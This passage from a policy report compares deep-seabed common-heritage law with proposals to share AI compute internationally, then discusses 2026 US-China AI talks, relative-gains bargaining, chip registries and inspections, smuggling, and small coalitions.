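### The deep seabed before and after 1994

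The most ambitious attempt to apply the common heritage principle was on the deep seabed. Parts of the Pacific floor are covered in potato-sized lumps of rock rich in manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed treating the seabed beyond national waters as the common heritage of mankind. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea did so, and set up the International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, to control mining in that area.

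Developing countries won an international company, called the Enterprise, that would mine the seabed for all members. Members would lend it money or guarantee its loans for a first mine. Private miners would have to sell it their technology on fair commercial terms if it could not buy equivalent equipment on the open market. The convention also limited production, partly to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

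Under the rule for reserving sites, a company applying for a site had to survey an area big enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The authority then chose one part to reserve for the Enterprise or a developing country, and the company got the other. Since the company did not know which part it would keep, it had no reason to divide the area so that one part had all the good rock. Poorer countries also received the survey data without paying for an expedition.

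President Reagan refused to sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, objecting above all to the forced sale of technology, the production limits and the lack of a guaranteed American say in decisions. Britain and West Germany did not sign either. By the early 1990s the convention was close to taking effect, but hardly any of the countries that could pay for it had joined, and governments renegotiated the seabed rules before it took effect.

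| Subject | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners had to sell it to the Enterprise if the market did not supply it | The Enterprise buys it on the market or gets it through joint ventures |
| Common mining company | Members had to help finance its first mine | It must start with joint ventures, and members owe it no mine |
| Production | Limits to protect mines on land | No such limits |
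| Reserved sites | Set aside for the Enterprise and developing countries | Kept, but the company that surveyed a site can apply for it if the Enterprise leaves it unused for long enough |

The changes persuaded most rich countries to join, and the convention now has about 170 parties. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, which governments had written largely to meet its objections, but the Senate has never approved the convention. Developing countries had therefore given up binding rights to technology and finance without getting the member they most wanted. By 2025 the Enterprise had not mined anything, and no one else had mined on a commercial scale.

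The reserved sites attracted users, though not quite as the negotiators intended. In 2011 the Pacific island of Nauru sponsored a company to explore one. That company is now a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that also controls a similar Tongan venture. Nauru and Tonga could earn fees and royalties if mining goes ahead, and neither could have financed a mine alone. But the Canadian firm holds most of the expertise and expects most of the profit from sites reserved for developing countries.

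In April 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters, under a 1980 American law. Within days, The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied for a permit to mine an area inside the one that Nauru had sponsored. The head of the International Seabed Authority objected, as did China. In January 2026 the American government began letting companies apply for exploration and mining together.

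The United States says it is not bound by a convention it never joined. The authority's supporters reply that the ban on claiming the seabed has become customary law, which binds even countries that haven't joined the convention. Theirs may be the better legal argument, but no international court can easily make the United States accept it. In his order, Trump did request a report on whether an international benefit-sharing mechanism would be feasible. Such a mechanism would be at the United States' discretion, much as a gift of compute is at the donor's.

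A newer agreement gives supporters of common heritage a more useful precedent. The treaty on marine life in the high seas took effect in January 2026 and covers the genetic resources of organisms found there. Each year, developed countries that join must pay into a special fund an amount equal to half their contribution to the treaty's ordinary budget. They owe this whether or not anyone traces a product to a particular organism. The sums will be small at first, but the payments are compulsory, unlike those to the Cali Fund for genetic data. The United States has not ratified this treaty either.

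### Which lessons apply to compute

The common heritage principle does not transfer well to compute. Nobody made the moon or the seabed, so a country that reaches them late can argue that the first arrivals have no better claim. That argument is harder to make about chips, which companies paid for. The space negotiators accepted this distinction in Article 12 of the Moon Agreement, under which vehicles, equipment and stations on the moon still belong to their owners. Even the strongest common heritage text would therefore give other countries a claim to lunar ice but not to the equipment used to mine it.

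Supporters of sharing could still argue that the public deserves a share because public research also contributed to AI. That could justify a tax or charge on particular companies, but data centres would still differ from space and the deep seabed, which nobody owned.

Unlike the geostationary orbit, the supply of chips grows every year, so a government could reserve part of the growth without taking away anything that a company already has. Suppose it required a new 100,000-chip data centre to set aside 1% of its capacity. At 70% use, those 1,000 chips would supply about 6.1 million GPU-hours a year, around two and a half times Gitau's estimate of Africa's present need. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $30 million, a small part of the price of such a site.

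Governments can ask for a share when companies want land, a grid connection, tax relief or an export licence. The American government has already asked for a share of the revenue from some chip sales to China, so there is a precedent for attaching one to a licence. Companies that had not yet built would know the cost in advance, which miners never could under the Moon Agreement.

A percentage would also stay useful for longer than a fixed allotment. The ITU reserved particular geostationary positions and frequencies, and then much of the satellite business moved to low orbits. A fixed pledge of today's chips would become outdated in the same way, while 1% of each new data centre would keep up with changes in technology. The seabed treaty's site rule could help prevent companies from setting aside their oldest chips or least reliable hours. If a company had to offer two comparable blocks of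 capacity and let the recipients choose one, it would gain little by making either one worse.

Someone would have to count the total number of chips, which is much easier than surveying the ocean floor. Al Ramiah and colleagues identify fabrication, distribution and user access as points where governments could control compute, and propose a global registry of chips. The registry could also show whether a supplier had set aside its 1%.

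Recipients would need more freedom than a simple national quota allows. Many could not use all their computing hours at first, just as they had no satellites for their orbital positions. They could lend the hours to a regional pool, or lease them for a limited time in return for training and hosted models. Permanent sales would be a mistake, because a foreign company could buy the reserve cheaply before the countries knew what it was worth.

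It is much harder to find a reason for the leading countries to agree. American satellites need protection from other countries' signals, so the United States has a strong interest in keeping the ITU working. Intelsat needed foreign partners even more, because an international telephone call needs a ground station at each end. Seabed miners didn't need foreign partners, because they could use their own ships and sell to their own customers. The United States stayed outside the convention without losing access to the ocean.

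AI compute is closer to seabed mining in this respect. A data centre in Virginia works whether or not Burundi has chips. American companies want foreign customers, minerals and data, and their government wants allies, but the United States can get most of these through separate deals with individual countries. A common reserve would have to offer the United States and China something they could not get through such deals. The most plausible candidate is protection from dangerous AI built elsewhere, because interference from a rival's model, like interference from a rival's satellite, can cross borders.

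## Whether rival powers could accept and verify common terms

The United States and China would each benefit from protection against dangerous AI built by the other, and they began discussing it in 2026. A common charter on access would require much more, because each would have to accept terms that might benefit its rival more than itself and find a way to check that the other was keeping them. Each would also be promising access to machines that companies own, under rules that a later government could change.

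### What Washington and Beijing discussed in 2026

In September 2026 China and the United States held their first AI dialogue under their existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that during Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, they agreed to hold more talks on AI's "risks and benefits" and to open a channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in a statement that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so it covers more than the kind of system that MIRI's draft treaty would ban.

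Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to compare how they test advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Bessent did not describe any way of checking this.

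None of these accounts mentions providing other countries with compute, data or models. The word "benefits" is broad enough to cover the subject in later talks, and the two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. But on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in other countries that Chinese customers rent remotely.

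Leaders and employees of AI companies also made proposals about the pace of AI development in 2026, but these do not offer other countries access to AI resources. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In November, Amodei outlined a law that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

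### When a deal helps a rival more

Neither power would lose much ground to the other by agreeing to incident alerts or human control of weapons, but it might by sharing compute. A government that sees AI as a contest may reject a deal that would benefit it if the deal would benefit its rival more. Political scientists call this the problem of relative gains.

Joseph Grieco expressed the idea in 1988 as the formula U = V − k(W − V), where U is the value a country puts on a deal, V is its own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k is how much the country minds a gap between the two gains. A country with a k of zero cares only about its own gain.

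The numbers in this table are only illustrative, and country A has a k of 1.

| Outcome | Gain to A | Gain to B | Value to A | A's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| The deal as offered | 2 | 5 | 2 − (5 − 2) = −1 | Refuses |
| The same deal, but B pays A 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 − (4 − 3) = 2 | Accepts |

Country A would accept the original deal if its k were below two-thirds. Otherwise B would have to compensate it, perhaps with minerals, market access or safety commitments. In practice, the two sides would first have to agree on how much each stood to gain, and each would have a reason to understate its own gain.

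American officials seem to think this way. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said in December that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence", and a country that believes this has a very high k.

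Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues criticise this "zero-sum game mindset" in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. They argue that export controls have not effectively restricted the spread of AI and may weaken the countries that impose them. They have a point about models, since China publishes some of the best open ones, but China's share of compute, about 10%, suggests that the controls have had some effect.

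How much relative gains matter also depends on what a charter would share. Selling frontier chips to China could change the balance of power between China and the United States. Shikoh Gitau estimates that 285 chips would meet Africa's present need, which is too few to affect that balance. Relative gains are therefore a weak reason to refuse poorer countries basic research access. They matter more if a recipient rents its chips to a rival's companies or builds its public services on a rival's models and standards.

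Including more countries might make agreement easier. The political scientist Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that relative gains matter most between two states and less as more states of similar size take part. But the United States and China together have about 82% of the world's AI compute, so negotiations over frontier chips would still be much like the two-country case.

### What the parties could check

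Some promises in a charter would be easy to check. A university that is due 100,000 GPU-hours can count the hours it receives. A supplier would find it harder to confirm that nobody had resold its chips. Checking a limit on training would require knowing how much computation every large cluster had done.

Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how close each is to practical use, basing the ratings on published research rather than new tests.

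| Method | What it could establish | What it would miss | Readiness | Secrets it might expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who is supposed to have each chip, from factory to disposal | What the chip computes, and for whom | Needs engineering but no basic research | The size and location of a country's stockpile |
| Data centre inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Undeclared sites, and activity between visits | Usable now in ordinary forms | Building layout, security, customers, possibly code |
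| On-chip metering | How much calculation a chip has done | What the resulting model can do, and any work on unmetered chips | Needs research; no working prototype | In principle only a total |

A registry would give each advanced chip an identity and record every change of owner. This is practical because fewer than two dozen factories could make fairly advanced chips in 2023. The record could be false, so the parties would also want to confirm each chip's location. A trusted server could send the chip a random number, which the chip would sign with a secret key and return. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would show that the chip was at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

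Inspectors could visit a data centre and compare its chips with the registry. Ansari finds no technical obstacle to periodic visits, but they take a lot of labour and leave gaps. The strictest audits are not yet feasible. They would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring designed to catch deception.

Electricity records can supply some of the missing evidence, but only roughly. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, which would be 0.15% of the load at a 100-megawatt site. Even a much larger training run can look like a climate simulation on an electricity meter. Software that examines a computer's activity in more detail has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work.

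A developer can also split a training run into smaller jobs. Training BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which someone could in theory divide into 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP, each too small to attract attention. Cloud companies would have to share customer information to detect the split. Startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents.

Metering would deal with this more directly by counting calculations inside each chip. In one design, thousands of tiny circuits would each track a usage allowance, and together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another design puts a separate monitoring processor in a sealed case with the chip. The cheapest option is to adapt the performance counters that chips already have, but engineers built those to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them through the chip's control software.

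Rivals would also have to trust whoever made the meter. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a few chips, but doing the same to thousands would be impractical. Ansari considers a hidden flaw added during design or manufacturing a more serious threat, because it would affect every chip in a production run. China would have good reason to suspect a meter designed in California and made in Taiwan. Publishing the design would let both sides examine it, though they would still need to check that the factory had followed it.

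Secrets are hardest to protect during inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers private factories in both the United States and China, lets a country undergoing a challenge inspection cover sensitive equipment and log off computers. These measures work when inspectors are looking for chemicals, but inspectors at an AI data centre would need to examine the computers themselves.

One proposal would have a developer save records at intervals during training, then rerun a few parts of it on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Inspectors could check those parts without free access to the developer's site. Nobody has yet made this secure and efficient enough for a treaty.

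### Chip smuggling and remote users

Recent evidence of chip smuggling shows how much a registry would have to improve on current practice. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." The computers were going to China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. His testimony was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

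*Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that Huang blamed a global supply chain with many tiers. His defence is that Nvidia did not know where the chips were going. According to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026), a Republican senator has demanded letters from the Commerce Department that would show what the department told Nvidia.

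The testimony confirms that chips reached China but not how many, and Epoch AI's highest estimate is more than five times its lowest. If Huang's defence is true, Nvidia, which supplies most of the world's AI compute, can lose track of its chips after a few resales. A registry would help only if every later buyer also had to report.

The registry would not catch remote use. Scott told the hearing of reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips could be exactly where the registry listed them. Cloud companies would need to check their customers' identities and owners, as banks do. Ansari thinks this is feasible soon, but a customer turned away by one company can go to another or split its work among several.

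A shared cluster for poorer countries would face the same suspicion. American officials would probably want to know who was using it, and some governments would dislike handing over a list of their researchers. Reporting only the largest users might satisfy both sides, because a student adapting a small model poses no threat.

### Promising machines that companies own

Five American companies hold most of the world's AI compute, so the US government would have to rent, tax or seize it before sharing any. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, so seizing chips might save little money.

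How much this matters depends on the size of the promise. Gitau's 2.5 million GPU-hours a year would cost about $10 million at international cloud prices, and a government could buy them like any other customer. If the United States instead promised 1% of the compute on its territory, or about 123,000 H100-equivalents, renting them all year at $4 an hour each would cost about $4.3 billion. Congress would have to approve that spending every year, and the companies would have to find the capacity in a market where demand already exceeds supply.

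Existing customers would object too. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so pledging machines that belong to Amazon or Microsoft could affect them. Pledging a share of new data centres would be less disruptive because some of that capacity is not yet under contract.

The Chinese government could probably direct its companies more easily, but those companies have far fewer chips to offer. If each power had to give the same percentage of its compute, the United States would therefore give about seven times as much as China.

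Governments have made promises about private property before. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, a state is responsible for its companies' activities in space and must authorise and supervise them. An AI charter could likewise make each state responsible for delivering what it promised, and let it decide whether to pay its companies or regulate them. Recipients could then complain to one government instead of several suppliers.

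### Promises that a supplier can withdraw

A supplier that accepts these terms could later withdraw. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report large training runs, but a new president revoked it 15 months later. The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but did not hold a second round before the US administration changed. Their new dialogue began within trade negotiations, so a tariff dispute could interrupt it.

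A treaty would be firmer, but a US president can withdraw from one too. George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice, without a Senate vote.

Even a small yearly risk adds up. If a supply arrangement has an 85% chance of surviving each year, it has about a 44% chance of lasting five years, which is roughly how long a country might use a set of chips. The percentages are again only illustrative.

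China may also stop buying American chips. Bessent said after Shenzhen that China had ordered few H200s, the best American chips it is allowed to buy, because it was trying to develop its own. He thinks China is probably many years behind. Ansari cites a model in which very strict export controls encourage a rival to build its own industry, while loose ones are easy to evade. Ansari estimates that chip manufacturing may stay concentrated enough for hardware controls to work until sometime between 2032 and 2036. Terms that depend on American control of supply could therefore stop working even if every American government kept them.

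A financial guarantee would protect poorer recipients better than another declaration. For example, a supplier could place $50 million with a development bank, enough to replace Gitau's 2.5 million GPU-hours for about five years at cloud prices. If the supplier withdrew, the bank would use the money to rent compute elsewhere. This would keep most research going, though it would not replace access to a frontier model that only one company offers.

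### Small coalitions or one agreement for everyone

These obstacles are the main argument for starting with a few willing countries. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but it required nothing of them, and they seem unlikely to accept duties to supply and inspect compute on the same terms. Ansari recommends starting with domestic regulation, then adding agreements between pairs of states, and finally a treaty with many members.

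Nuclear governance only partly followed the pattern Ansari describes. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, five years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, but their first agreements limiting their own nuclear arsenals came in 1972, after the treaty had taken effect. The new channel for AI incidents resembles the hotline, and it may be useful without leading to a larger agreement.

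A coalition of other countries could provide basic access without the United States or China. Those countries have about 18% of the world's AI compute, or roughly 3.1 million H100-equivalents. One per cent of that, used 70% of the time, would supply about 190 million GPU-hours a year, some 75 times Gitau's estimate. American companies own some of these machines, so the coalition would have to pay to use them or rely on publicly owned ones. It would still need American or Chinese chips when it replaced the machines.

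Supporters of a universal agreement worry that a narrower one would leave some countries out. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's group wants a system centred on the United Nations, because AI's risks cross borders and no country can avoid them through its own laws. Ansari notes that researchers have called countries without the relevant hardware the "Compute Desert". A coalition of suppliers could write rules for these countries without including them in the negotiations.

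Coalitions may also deepen the division they were meant to work around. If one group adopts American security standards and another adopts Chinese technical ones, their members will find it harder to share equipment later. Membership can also quickly become a test of loyalty, as shown by the US State Department's draft letter warning partners against rival initiatives.

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, is evidence for both sides. The G7 countries created it in 1989 with 16 members. It has no treaty, so members apply common standards through their own laws and review one another's performance. China joined in 2007, and more than 200 countries and territories have now committed to the standards. But many of them had little part in writing the rules, and a poor country that the group lists as a weak performer can find it harder to do business with foreign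 banks.

Starting with a small coalition is the more realistic way to provide access, since researchers who need GPU-hours now would otherwise have to wait for two rivals to trust each other. An AI coalition could avoid some of the task force's faults by giving recipients votes from the start and admitting members of both Pax Silica and WAICO. It could also publish its registry format so that the two powers could adopt the format later without joining the coalition. The US government might still object to its partners taking part, so the coalition would be safer if it limited itself to research computing and avoided any role in supplying frontier chips.
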